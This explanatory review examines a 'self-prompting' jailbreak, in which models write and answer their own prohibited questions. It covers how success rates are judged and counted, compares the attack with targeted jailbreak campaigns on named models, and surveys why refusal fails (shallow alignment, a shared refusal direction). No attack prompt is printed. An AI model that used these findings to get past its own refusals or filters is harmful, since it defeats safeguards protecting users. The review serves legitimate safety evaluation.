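The counts also don't show what an ordinary chatbot user could have read. In preliminary tests on several companies' websites, the researchers saw some systems write a complete response and then remove it within a few seconds, apparently because a separate filter had detected unsafe content. A user could still have read or copied some of the text before it disappeared.

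Before publication, Guo and colleagues sent the prompt to the developers of all the models they had tested, and warned that some of their examples might no longer work as a result. If one of those models now refuses the prompt, a reader can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the developer has since fixed the problem. The fix could be a filter for that one prompt or a broader change that covers self-prompting in general. Guo and colleagues also planned to restrict access to their code for a time because of the risk of misuse.

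Developers have since replaced the leading models in the study, and there appears to be no published replication on 2026 models. The high success rates are good evidence about Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 as they were in summer 2025, but not direct evidence about successors such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Newer models follow complicated instructions better, which could make them more vulnerable to self-prompting, but their developers have had more than a year to train against it.

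A later paper, *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026), tests a technique called "Involuntary In-Context Learning" on two Gemini models. Its terminology makes it easy to mistake for a replication, but the testers supplied the harmful requests, so the attack is objective-specific.

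## How to measure an attack that has no preset goal

The widely used benchmarks AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT supply the harmful requests, and the last two also supply a method for judging the answers. In self-prompting, the model writes the requests, so the tester has to decide afterwards whether the model should have refused each request, as well as whether it answered.

### Scoring an answer without a given request

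The usual success rate counts a response only if it violates the safety policy and addresses the request on the tester's list. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out both conditions in *TeleAI-Safety*, a large collection of attacks, defences and judging methods. Self-prompting has no such list, so the judge has to take the request from the model's own output. Each item is then a question and an answer, and it counts as unsafe if the developer prohibits answering that question and the model actually answered it.

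StrongREJECT's scoring formula shows why the question needs a check of its own. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a response gets the score

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. A detailed and convincing recipe for onion soup gets the maximum score of 1. This does no harm when somebody has vetted the list of requests beforehand. In self-prompting nobody has, so a model that wrote mild questions and answered them well would look completely broken.

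### The model chooses what it is tested on

Let w_k be the share of the model's questions that concern subject k, and r_k the share of those questions that it answers unsafely. The overall rate of unsafe answers is then

$$\sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

With a fixed list, the tester sets the weights w_k. In self-prompting, they depend on what the model happens to write.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 90 per cent of questions about fraud and 10 per cent of questions about weapons. On a list split equally between the two, it scores 50 per cent. If the model itself writes the questions, and writes nine about fraud for every one about weapons, it scores 82 per cent, although its refusal behaviour is the same.

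The weights can hide a weakness almost completely, as the restricted tests by Guo and colleagues show. They ran the restricted prompt ten times for each of three models, on a topic that the model had almost never chosen:

| Model and topic | Unsafe answers on the topic, any subject allowed (1,000 requested) | Unsafe answers on the topic, subject fixed (100 requested) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, self-harm | 1 | 67 |
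| Grok 4, elections | 0 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, sex crimes | 0 | 27 |

Claude Opus 4.1's result is less clear than the other two. The model wrote 57 unsafe answers in the restricted test, but the judge, Llama Guard 4, assigned 30 of them to other topics. Either the model strayed from the subject or the judge mislabelled some of the answers.

Setting the topic doesn't control how serious the questions are. "Why do people fall for scams?" and a request for a ready-to-send scam email both concern fraud, but only the second is clearly something to refuse. The instruction to write questions that a model would normally reject discourages mild ones, but the model writing them still has to judge which ones qualify, and a topic label doesn't show whether it judged well.

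### Counting attempts and counting answers

The two figures that Guo and colleagues report for each model can be written as formulas. If X_i is the number of unsafe answers in attempt i, then the number of successful attempts, A, and the average number of unsafe answers per successful attempt, B, are

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}[X_i \geq 1] \qquad\qquad B = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{100} X_i$$

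A can be high even when most of the answers are harmless. Suppose each of the ten answers in an attempt is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^10. With p at 0.2, this comes to

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

so about 89 per cent of attempts succeed, although on average only two answers in ten are unsafe. Other values of p give the following results:

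| Chance that an answer is unsafe | Successful attempts | Unsafe answers per attempt, all attempts | Unsafe answers per attempt, successful ones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 65% | 1 | 1.54 |
| 20% | 89% | 2 | 2.24 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | 5.00 |

The last column averages only over successful attempts, which by definition have at least one unsafe answer, so it cannot fall below 1. This makes a weak attack look stronger than it is. The effect is tiny for the leading models in the self-prompting study, where most answers were unsafe, but it could mislead readers about a model that usually refuses.

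Counting by attempt also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless answers and the model writes only harmless answers. Then 40 per cent of the attempts would count as successes (first row of the table), while the rate per answer would be wrong by only 5 percentage points.

### Unsafe answers come in clusters

The calculation assumes that the answers in an attempt are independent, which can be tested against the published figures. In the August 2025 version of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 91 successful attempts with an average of 8.24 unsafe answers each, or about 750 unsafe answers out of the 1,000 requested. If the answers were independent and each had a 75 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of an attempt with no unsafe answers would be 0.25^10, or about one in a million. Nearly every run of 100 attempts would then have no failures, but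 Gemini's run had nine.

If the answers were independent, each would need only a 21 per cent chance of being unsafe for 91 out of 100 attempts to succeed. That would make about 214 unsafe answers in total, far fewer than 750.

The figures in Guo and colleagues' paper imply that unsafe answers cluster by attempt, though the paper does not discuss this. In most attempts Gemini wrote mainly unsafe answers, and in a few it wrote none that counted. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 show the same pattern, with six and seven failed attempts respectively, even though a high share of their answers were unsafe.

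One likely reason is that a model generates each token from the text so far, so a reply that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one. Gemini may have refused the whole prompt nine times, or it may have swapped the labels on its questions, as GPT-4.1-mini tended to, so none of its unsafe answers counted. A filter could also have blocked the entire reply, or the judge could have mishandled an unusual layout. The totals don't distinguish between these causes.

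Clustering also makes the results less precise than 1,000 independent answers would be. Suppose Gemini has two modes. In one it complies and each answer has an 82.4 per cent chance of being unsafe, and in the other it writes nothing unsafe. This is the simplest assumption that fits both published numbers. The 1,000 answers then provide about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the margin of error on Gemini's rate of 75 per cent grows from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points.

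### How far automated judges can be trusted

The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the responses with three judges. The first was a program that counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was Qwen3-30B, a language model that scored responses using StrongREJECT's instructions and counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

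Attacks that translated the request into a less widely used language succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to the phrase list, 62.7 per cent according to the classifier and 2.7 per cent according to Qwen3. They ranked first among the eight attacks with the first two judges and last with Qwen3. Many responses contained neither a refusal nor an answer. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses selected for one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

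Qwen3 was not always the strictest judge, since an attack based on fictional scenarios scored 37.3 per cent with Qwen3 and zero with the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual responses, so they could not tell how often each judge was wrong.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* provides a human comparison. Its experiments used five attacks, four models and 200 AdvBench requests. Five graduate students assessed the responses and settled disagreements by majority vote. Averaged over the 20 combinations of attack and model, the success rates were:

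| Judge | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 70.0% |
| Llama Guard | 39.4% |
| GPT-4 | 38.6% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 35.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
| The five students | 11.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2.0% |

Llama Guard's result is the most relevant here because Guo and colleagues used a later version of the classifier to count successes in their self-prompting study. Llama Guard counted more than three times as many successes as the students did, which might suggest that the study's counts are inflated to a similar degree.

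The students and Llama Guard applied different standards. The students judged whether a response fulfilled the original request, while Llama Guard looks for unsafe content of any kind. In one example, the request concerned physical assault and the response discussed assault on the internet, so J (the request was fulfilled) is 0 but U (the output is prohibited) can be 1. Some of the disagreement between Llama Guard and the students is therefore not an error in an untargeted test.

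Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, found the opposite problem. They collected responses from GPT-4o mini to eleven kinds of attack, removed the obvious refusals, and had people label the remaining 330. They counted a response as a success only if it was based on a correct reading of the request and answered it completely. The published results imply that just 73 met this standard.

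One existing method, which combines a list of refusal phrases with Llama Guard, identified none of the 73 successful attacks. It was still 77.9 per cent accurate, the same as a judge that labels every attack a failure. Accuracy therefore means little without the share of successful attacks that the judge identified.

StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the eight existing methods, at 80.9 per cent, but it missed about three-quarters of the successful attacks. A language model using HarmBench's instructions recognised 81 per cent of them, but nearly half the responses it flagged were failures. Huang and colleagues designed a judge that strips irrelevant text from a response before assessing it, and it was 97.3 per cent accurate. They also built the test, so results on someone else's labelled responses would be more convincing.

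In one test, Llama Guard flagged far too many responses by one human standard, and in another, as part of a different method, it flagged none. The tests used different responses and applied the classifier differently, so neither error rate applies to self-prompting. The August 2025 version of the study also does not give a figure for how closely Llama Guard 4 agreed with people.

### Answers that look harmful but are useless

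An answer can have the tone and subject of prohibited content and still be useless. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* sorts responses into five kinds. If a reader asks the publisher's chatbot who committed the murder in a particular novel, the chatbot may refuse or give an irrelevant answer about the plot of a different book. It may also give an unhelpful answer, such as that the murderer had motive and opportunity, or an incorrect one that names the wrong character. The attack succeeds only if the chatbot names the right character.

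A judge who hasn't read the novel can't tell the wrong name from the right one, because both look like leaks. StrongREJECT has the same weakness because it rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it is true. A fluent, detailed answer that is wrong can therefore get the maximum score.

In the experiments, unhelpful answers were a common reason for failure and incorrect ones were fairly rare. The paper attributes the unhelpful answers to the way attackers disguise requests, which can distract a model into writing at length about something else. The share of incorrect answers may be underestimated, since spotting a subtle error in chemistry or medicine takes an expert in that subject.

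Testers can measure accuracy directly by replacing the harmful subject with a harmless one. Huang and colleagues describe how Nikolić and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to verify, then attacked the models and checked their answers. Nikolić and colleagues call the loss of accuracy under attack the "jailbreak tax". An attack that gets past every refusal can still be of little use if it greatly reduces accuracy. Huang and colleagues fairly object that mathematics and biology questions may not represent real malicious requests, but the test is still worth running.

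The same method could work for self-prompting. A tester could train a model to refuse arithmetic, have it write and answer its own sums, and check the answers with a calculator. The model might score highly only because it wrote very easy sums, so the tester would also need to give the same sums to the original model, from before the refusal training.

It's hard to guess how large the tax would be. Self-prompting does not disguise a given request, so it avoids one common cause of off-topic answers. But the model has to follow complicated instructions while it writes, which could make its answers worse. The August 2025 version of the study reports no check of whether the answers were correct.

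### What a sound report would contain

A report on an untargeted attack should give the rate per answer and the rate per attempt, both calculated over all attempts. Ideally, it would also give the number of attempts that produced each possible count of unsafe answers, from zero to ten. If each answer independently had a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, 89 per cent of attempts would succeed, close to Gemini's 91 per cent. But only about 3 per cent of those attempts would have five or more unsafe answers, compared with about 91 per cent for Gemini under the two-mode assumption. The report should also explain what happened in the failed attempts, because refusing the task and misunderstanding it need different treatment.

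Measuring topic coverage requires two kinds of test. An open test shows which subjects come up when the prompt doesn't specify one, and separate tests restricted to each subject show how the model behaves on the rest. People should rate how serious the questions are before they see the answers, so that a lurid answer doesn't make a mild question seem worse.

Human reviewers should also check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including those on answers it marked as safe. With 200 flagged answers and 90 per cent agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing verdicts on individual responses rather than totals. They also suggest rerunning the judge on identical responses to see whether its verdicts change. Checking accuracy is a separate task that needs reviewers who know the subject.

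The report also needs a baseline of plain requests, because repeating a request can produce a high success rate even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 AdvBench requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of the three judges recorded a success. When they sent each request 100 times, the share with at least one success rose to 100 per cent according to the list of refusal phrases, 80 per cent according to the classifier and 50 per cent according to Qwen3. An informal reading of the responses put the share at about 42 per cent. As judged by Qwen3, none of the eight attacks had scored above 30 per cent on the same model, though they were scored on far fewer responses per request.

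The best baseline for self-prompting would be to ask the same model each question it wrote, in a new conversation, with no attack and the same number of tries. Refusals to nearly all of them would show that the attack got past the model's refusal, but if the model answers most of them, the questions were mild and the attack achieved little. Guo and colleagues' August 2025 results include no such comparison, so they don't show how many of the 853 unsafe answers from GPT-4.1 could have been obtained by asking directly.

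## How the results compare with objective-specific attacks

The most direct comparison comes from the self-prompting study, in which Guo and colleagues ran their attack both with the subject left open and with it fixed, using the same models and the same judge. Comparisons with other studies are less direct because the models, judges and ways of counting differ.

### Open runs and runs confined to one topic

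The confined runs produced many unsafe answers on topics the models had almost never chosen in the open runs, so a topic's rarity in open runs does not show that it is well protected. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote 670 times as many unsafe answers about self-harm per run when the prompt named that topic.

Of the unsafe answers, 67 of 69 from GPT-4.1 and 77 of 94 from Grok 4 were on topic. Claude Opus 4.1's result is more compatible with real protection, since fewer than half of its unsafe answers were about its topic, sex crimes.

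Fixing the topic did not consistently weaken the attack. Unsafe answers on any subject, as a share of the answers requested, fell from 85 to 69 per cent for GPT-4.1, rose from 75 to 94 per cent for Grok 4, and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.1, from 60 to 57 per cent. Each model had only ten runs with a fixed topic, so two or three failed runs would be enough to explain GPT-4.1's fall. The researchers also tried just one topic per model, chosen at random from those that had rarely come up for that model, so the results cover only three pairs of model and topic.

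A confined run sits between the two classes of attack, because the attacker names a subject but no request. Let S be the set of requests that the attacker would be content to see answered. The attack succeeds when

$$\max_{g \in S} J(g, M(x)) = 1$$

An attack is objective-specific if S contains a single request, in effect untargeted if S contains every prohibited request, and a confined run if S contains every prohibited request about elections. For example, a user of the publisher's chatbot might want any spoiler, a spoiler from one author's books, the ending of one novel, or the name of the murderer. S is smaller for each successive goal, and only the last two or so look clearly like objective-specific attacks.

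For a fixed prompt, shrinking S can't raise the chance of success. But an attacker who narrows the aim usually changes the prompt too, and the confined runs show that the new prompt can make up for any loss when S is a whole topic. They don't show whether it would when S is a single request.

### The two classes point by point

| | Self-prompting | Objective-specific attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | A prompt with no harmful request, at most a topic | A harmful request and a way of getting it answered |
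| Who chooses the content | The model | The attacker |
| What counts as success | Any prohibited answer | An answer to that request |
| Topic coverage | Whatever the model writes about | Whatever is on the list of requests |
| Dependence on model ability | Often fails on models that follow instructions poorly | Can work on weak models, but their answers may be wrong |
| Use to a person with a definite aim | Low, unless the right answer happens to come up | High, if the answer is correct |

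A model's ability largely determines whether self-prompting works. With an objective-specific attack, a weak model may comply readily but give a useless answer, so ability affects how useful the answer is more than whether the attack succeeds.

Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Some jailbreaks lowered a model's usefulness by up to 91 per cent, while at least one did not lower it at all. An attack's success rate did not clearly predict how much usefulness the model lost. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger, more capable models did not lose less.

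Newer models show the opposite trend. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, five biology benchmarks and five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The more capable models lost less performance, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. These results are the better guide to current systems, although they cover one company's models and one science, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the classifiers that now protect commercial models.

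In both studies the testers supplied the questions, so neither measures how accurate self-prompted answers are. Together, the studies suggest that an attacker who gets a model to answer a specific question is more likely to get a correct answer now than a few years ago.

### A large objective-specific campaign

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), published by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in June, describes a typical campaign of this kind. Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories, and ran four families of automated attack against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Three other models reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least two classified the response as harmful.

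The most effective family of attacks succeeded on 901 requests (11.5 per cent) against Opus 4.8 and 477 (6.1 per cent) against Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies did far better than attacks that used fixed disguises.

These are worst-case rates, because the other three families did less well. The least effective family accounted for 46,956 of the roughly 67,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, so pooling all four gives a rate of only 2.4 per cent. Even the worst-case rate may understate the chance of success for someone who wants one particular answer, because they could try all four families in turn. Opus 4.8 gave 1,620 harmful responses in total, so the share of requests on which at least one family succeeded must lie between 11.5 per cent, if the other families succeeded on no additional requests, and 20.7 per cent, if every success was on a different request.

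Franco's revised version requires at least four of five judges to agree, and the headline worst-case rates drop to 8.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent for Fable 5. The campaign against these two models was the same, so the change comes from the judging. One of the original three judges had approved 99 to 100 per cent of the responses it judged, so a response needed only one more vote. The revision also adds a newer model, Fable 5.1, with a worst-case rate of 8.8 per cent.

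A low number of successes on a topic is much stronger evidence of resistance in objective-specific attacks than in open self-prompting. In the revised results, the most effective family of attacks succeeded on 83 of roughly 730 cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8, but on only four against Fable 5. That is good evidence that Fable 5 resisted this family of attacks on cybersecurity. Grok 4's zero on elections was much weaker evidence, because nobody had yet asked it about elections.

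Fable 5's overall advantage is hard to interpret because the model often returned no text. On the two attack families that Franco ran in full against all three models, Fable 5 responded in 56 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 91 per cent. When Franco counted only the attempts that drew a response, the most effective family succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1 per cent against Opus 4.8. Returning no text does protect users from harmful answers, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it does reply.

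Even two objective-specific tests can give results that seem to conflict for the same model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes another such test. It counts an attack only if a single reusable technique works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and it measures the cost in dollars of finding one. That cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and Fable 5 was one of two models for which no such technique was found. This is compatible with Franco's 6.1 per cent, because Franco's most effective attack searched afresh for each request and didn't need a single technique that worked on most of them.

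### Why 11.5 per cent cannot be set beside 90 out of 100

The self-prompting study's success rates and the 11.5 per cent for Franco's most effective family measure different things. Several models in the self-prompting study produced unsafe answers in more than 90 of 100 attempts, but each attempt repeated the same prompt and needed only one unsafe answer out of ten. Franco's figure is the share of searches that got a harmful response, with each search targeting one of 7,826 different requests.

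The effect of the counting rule alone is easy to work out. Suppose someone draws ten of Franco's requests at random and calls the batch a success if the attack worked on at least one of them:

| Model and panel | Successful requests | Successful batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, three judges | 11.5% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8, five judges | 8.5% | 59% |
| Fable 5, three judges | 6.1% | 47% |
| Fable 5, five judges | 5.0% | 40% |

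Opus 4.8's figure rises from 11.5 to 71 per cent on the same responses. The 71 per cent still isn't comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 91 out of 100, because the two studies tested different models and used different judges. Most importantly, the models in the self-prompting study wrote their own questions, while Franco's were given theirs from a list.

One way to put both kinds of attack on the same scale would be to start from a fixed list D of requests and ask how many of them the self-prompted answers happen to fulfil. If an attack produces the answers y₁ to y_m, its coverage of the list is

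$$C = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{g \in D}\; \max_{1 \le i \le m} J(g, y_i)$$

This metric uses the same judge J as an ordinary attack success rate. An attacker gets credit for each request on the list that the model answers, even by chance, but no extra credit for repeated answers.

On this scale, GPT-4.1's 853 unsafe answers from self-prompting would cover 10.9 per cent of Franco's list (853 of 7,826 requests) if each fulfilled a different request. Coverage could be higher only if some answers fulfilled several requests. The true figure would almost certainly be much lower, because most of the answers concerned non-violent crime and some probably resembled one another. More attempts would raise it, but by less and less as the model returned to the same questions.

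The Purple Problem provides a harmless version. Suppose a model writes 1,000 colour quiz questions and uses the forbidden word, "purple", in 900 of the answers. The quizzes happen to answer 20 of the tester's 285 prepared questions. The attack's rate per answer is 90 per cent, which is the figure that matters to someone who just wants the model to say the word. Its coverage is 7 per cent, which matters more to someone who wants an answer to a particular question from the list.

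### Does self-prompting make other attacks less necessary?

Guo and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2026 journal version that the weakness makes existing attacks "seem less necessary until it is patched". They had made the same claim in their NeurIPS abstract, but not in the August 2025 abstract. They base it on the attack's wide scope and the number of models it affected.

The claim is reasonable for some purposes. One prohibited answer is enough to show that a model's refusal can fail, and self-prompting provides it without a list of requests or any knowledge of a harmful subject. Objective-specific attacks can do this too, since an attacker who will accept any prohibited answer can work through a list of requests and keep whatever the model answers. In Franco's campaign, both models gave harmful responses in all ten categories, but that took tens of thousands of attempts, whereas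 the self-prompting study sent each model one prompt 100 times.

Self-prompting may also be useful for collecting training data. A developer who wants to improve refusal training or a classifier needs many varied examples of prohibited questions and answers, in almost any order. Self-prompting produces the question, the answer and a label together. The open runs would yield many examples about non-violent crime and almost none about some other subjects, but the confined runs suggest that a developer could fill many of these gaps by naming topics.

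A harder problem to solve with such data is that the questions reflect a model's criteria for refusal, which may differ from what people with bad intentions actually ask. A classifier trained only on textbook examples of forbidden questions might miss awkward, indirect or highly technical ones. A developer would still want requests from real misuse or from subject experts, which means returning to the objective-specific approach.

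The claim is weakest for a person with a specific harmful aim, who needs the answer to one question, because in self-prompting the model generates the questions. Naming a topic helps only up to a point. A reader who wants to know who committed the murder in a particular novel gains little from ten spoilers for other books, even by the same author. If the reader names the novel and asks for the murderer, the attack becomes objective-specific, and its success on other novels doesn't show that it will work on this one.

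Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, draw the same contrast between self-prompting and their own related attack, in which the attacker supplies the request. They treat the two as different threat models and argue that theirs covers the case that matters in practice, an adversary with a specific objective. The difference is real, though they have an interest in stressing it.

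Lack of control matters less to an attacker who only wants to embarrass a company, or who would accept any of a broad class of answers, such as ideas for a scam. For these attackers S is large, and an untargeted attack may work nearly as well as one with a specific goal. How much self-prompting can replace other attacks therefore depends on how specific the attacker's goal is, which the published success rates don't measure.

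The words "until it is patched" limit the claim further. Once companies had blocked the prompt, objective-specific attacks would be as necessary as before. Testers would also need them to check whether a patched model refuses the prohibited subjects more reliably or only recognises the prompt.

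## Why one prompt can affect refusal across many topics

Guo and colleagues leave open why their self-prompting attack worked so well. Other researchers have proposed several explanations for jailbreaks in general, and more than one can be true. Some concern what a model learns about refusing during training, and others what happens inside it as it processes a prompt and generates a response. Nearly all the evidence comes from attacks that start with a specific request, or from direct changes to a model's internals, so applying any of these explanations to self-prompting is an extrapolation.

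### Competing aims

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that later papers still use. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict by giving an instruction that the model would have to break in order to refuse.

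Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on their two explanations, and these worked on more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests they tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. This supports the explanations only moderately, since an attack can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it. They also argued that making models larger would not resolve the conflict, because it comes from what the training rewards.

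Guo and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for self-prompting. They suggest that a model working on a formal task may "shift focus towards task completion" and away from the limits it learned in training. The August 2025 version of their study does not compare the task with a plainer version.

The best evidence that a task can compete with refusal comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with 8 billion parameters on 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, asking each question once in open-ended form and once as multiple choice. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice form, even for questions they usually refused in the open-ended form. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest, so they had the knowledge even when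 they refused.

In one of the models, Llama 3.1, most of the effect came from the instruction about the form of the answer. For questions the model usually refused, this instruction cut the probability that it would begin a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. The model has 32 layers, which are the successive stages of computation behind each token. With the multiple-choice form, the choice of letter emerged within a few middle layers, while the refusal in the open form built up gradually over many layers.

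To test whether choosing a letter was crowding out refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten components that contributed most to the choice. The probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, whereas switching off randomly chosen components had little effect. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusal, but the recovery was small, and refusal did not return at all in the second model, Qwen3. Picking a letter also reveals much less than writing a full answer, so the parallel with self-prompting is loose.

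If competing aims explain self-prompting, the models that follow instructions best should be the most vulnerable, and they should refuse a plainer request for the same material. Weak models did fail at self-prompting, but they couldn't carry out the task, so their failure doesn't favour this explanation over others. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are harder to explain. These reasoning models have extensive training on formal problems, so they should have been easy to attack if working on such a problem were enough to suppress refusal, but they resisted. OpenAI teaches its reasoning models to work through a written policy, which may have outweighed the effect.

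### Unfamiliar inputs

The other explanation from Wei and colleagues is mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from an enormous range of text, and its later refusal training covers a much narrower range. The model can therefore understand and carry out some kinds of request that its refusal training did not cover. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats these two explanations as the prominent hypothesis, but notes that the reasons for such failures remain poorly understood.

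Self-prompting is unfamiliar in a specific way. A refusal example usually pairs a harmful question q from a user with a refusal, so q is part of the prompt x. In self-prompting the model writes q itself, so q is part of the output so far:

$$\text{training: } \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x),\; q \text{ in } x \qquad\qquad \text{self-prompting: } \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x, y_{<t}),\; q \text{ in } y_{<t}$$

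Training raises the first probability, but the second rises with it only if the trained behaviour generalises far enough, and developers can't assume it will.

Some evidence suggests that timing matters. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied four open models and located the decision to refuse at the last token before the answer begins. In self-prompting, no harmful question exists at that point. The prompt does ask for questions that a model would reject, but that is a much vaguer warning sign than a request for help with fraud.

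A model trained to refuse a harmful request can still answer a nearly identical one. Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied one such case in *ASGUARD*, where a small grammatical change often gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They traced the weakness to a few components and retrained the model around them, which cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 42 to 8 per cent. This suggests that the original training had missed that form of request. But the retrained model also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious, with the rate rising from 28.9 to 66.8 per cent. It seems to have learned to refuse more readily in general, as well as to handle the missing form.

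On this explanation, the gap lies in the form of the task rather than its subject, so a prompt that bypasses refusal should do so on many topics at once, as Guo and colleagues found. Two further predictions remain untested. The model should refuse its own questions when a user asks them in a new conversation, and retraining it on self-prompting examples about a few topics should restore refusal on the others too. If each topic needed its own examples, the unfamiliar form could not fully explain the effect.

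### Refusal in the first few words

A model's refusal depends heavily on how its answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025, call this shallow safety alignment. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and compared, token by token, what a safety-trained model and its untrained base version would each predict next:

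$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model predicts much the same words as a model that never learned to refuse.

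Qi and colleagues also showed that the opening of an answer can by itself strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Ordinary text rarely follows such an opening with help, so a developer can make a model look safe just by making the opening likely. Conversely, when an answer had already begun harmfully, the safety-trained models continued it harmfully more than half the time.

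*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why training concentrates on the start of a reply. Suppose the publisher's chatbot is learning the reply "I can't reveal the ending of this novel". At first it gives the first token a probability of 0.01, so the loss on that token is −ln 0.01, about 4.6. After "I can't reveal the", the word "ending" is easy to predict. If its probability is already 0.9, its loss is only about 0.1. Training has little left to correct in the later words, so it mostly changes how the model predicts the first ones.

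As Qi and colleagues point out, people also rarely write sample answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for continuing a harmful opening, because it rarely produces one.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that even Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted better than most, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), a defence paper, still describes shallow alignment as the normal state of current models. However, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples reduced this weakness, making the suppression of unsafe text about 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

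In self-prompting, the model begins the task and writes a question before it gives its first harmful answer, so it is already past the opening of the reply, where refusal is strongest. This would fit the finding that unsafe answers cluster by attempt. If the explanation is right, unsafe answers should also be more common towards the end of a reply than at the start, but the published totals don't show where in a reply they occur.

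Shallow training explains the results only if the model's tendency to refuse is tied to the start of the whole reply. Otherwise, the model could still refuse at the start of any of the ten answers. But Qi and colleagues didn't test replies that contain several answers.

### One signal for many kinds of refusal

If refusals on different topics rely on the same part of a model, interfering with that part would affect all of them. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. A direction is a pattern across that list that can be stronger or weaker. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening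 it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

A shared refusal signal is the most direct explanation for why one prompt can affect many topics. If a model's refusals about fraud, weapons and self-harm all need the same signal, a prompt that weakens it will affect all of them. Arditi and colleagues changed the models' internals, which a chatbot user can't do, but they also found that one known type of attack prompt suppresses the same signal. No published study appears to have measured this signal during self-prompting.

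Later work has complicated the picture. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals of eleven kinds, including refusals of hate speech, of help with crime, and of requests too vague to answer. They measured how similar two directions a and b are by their cosine:

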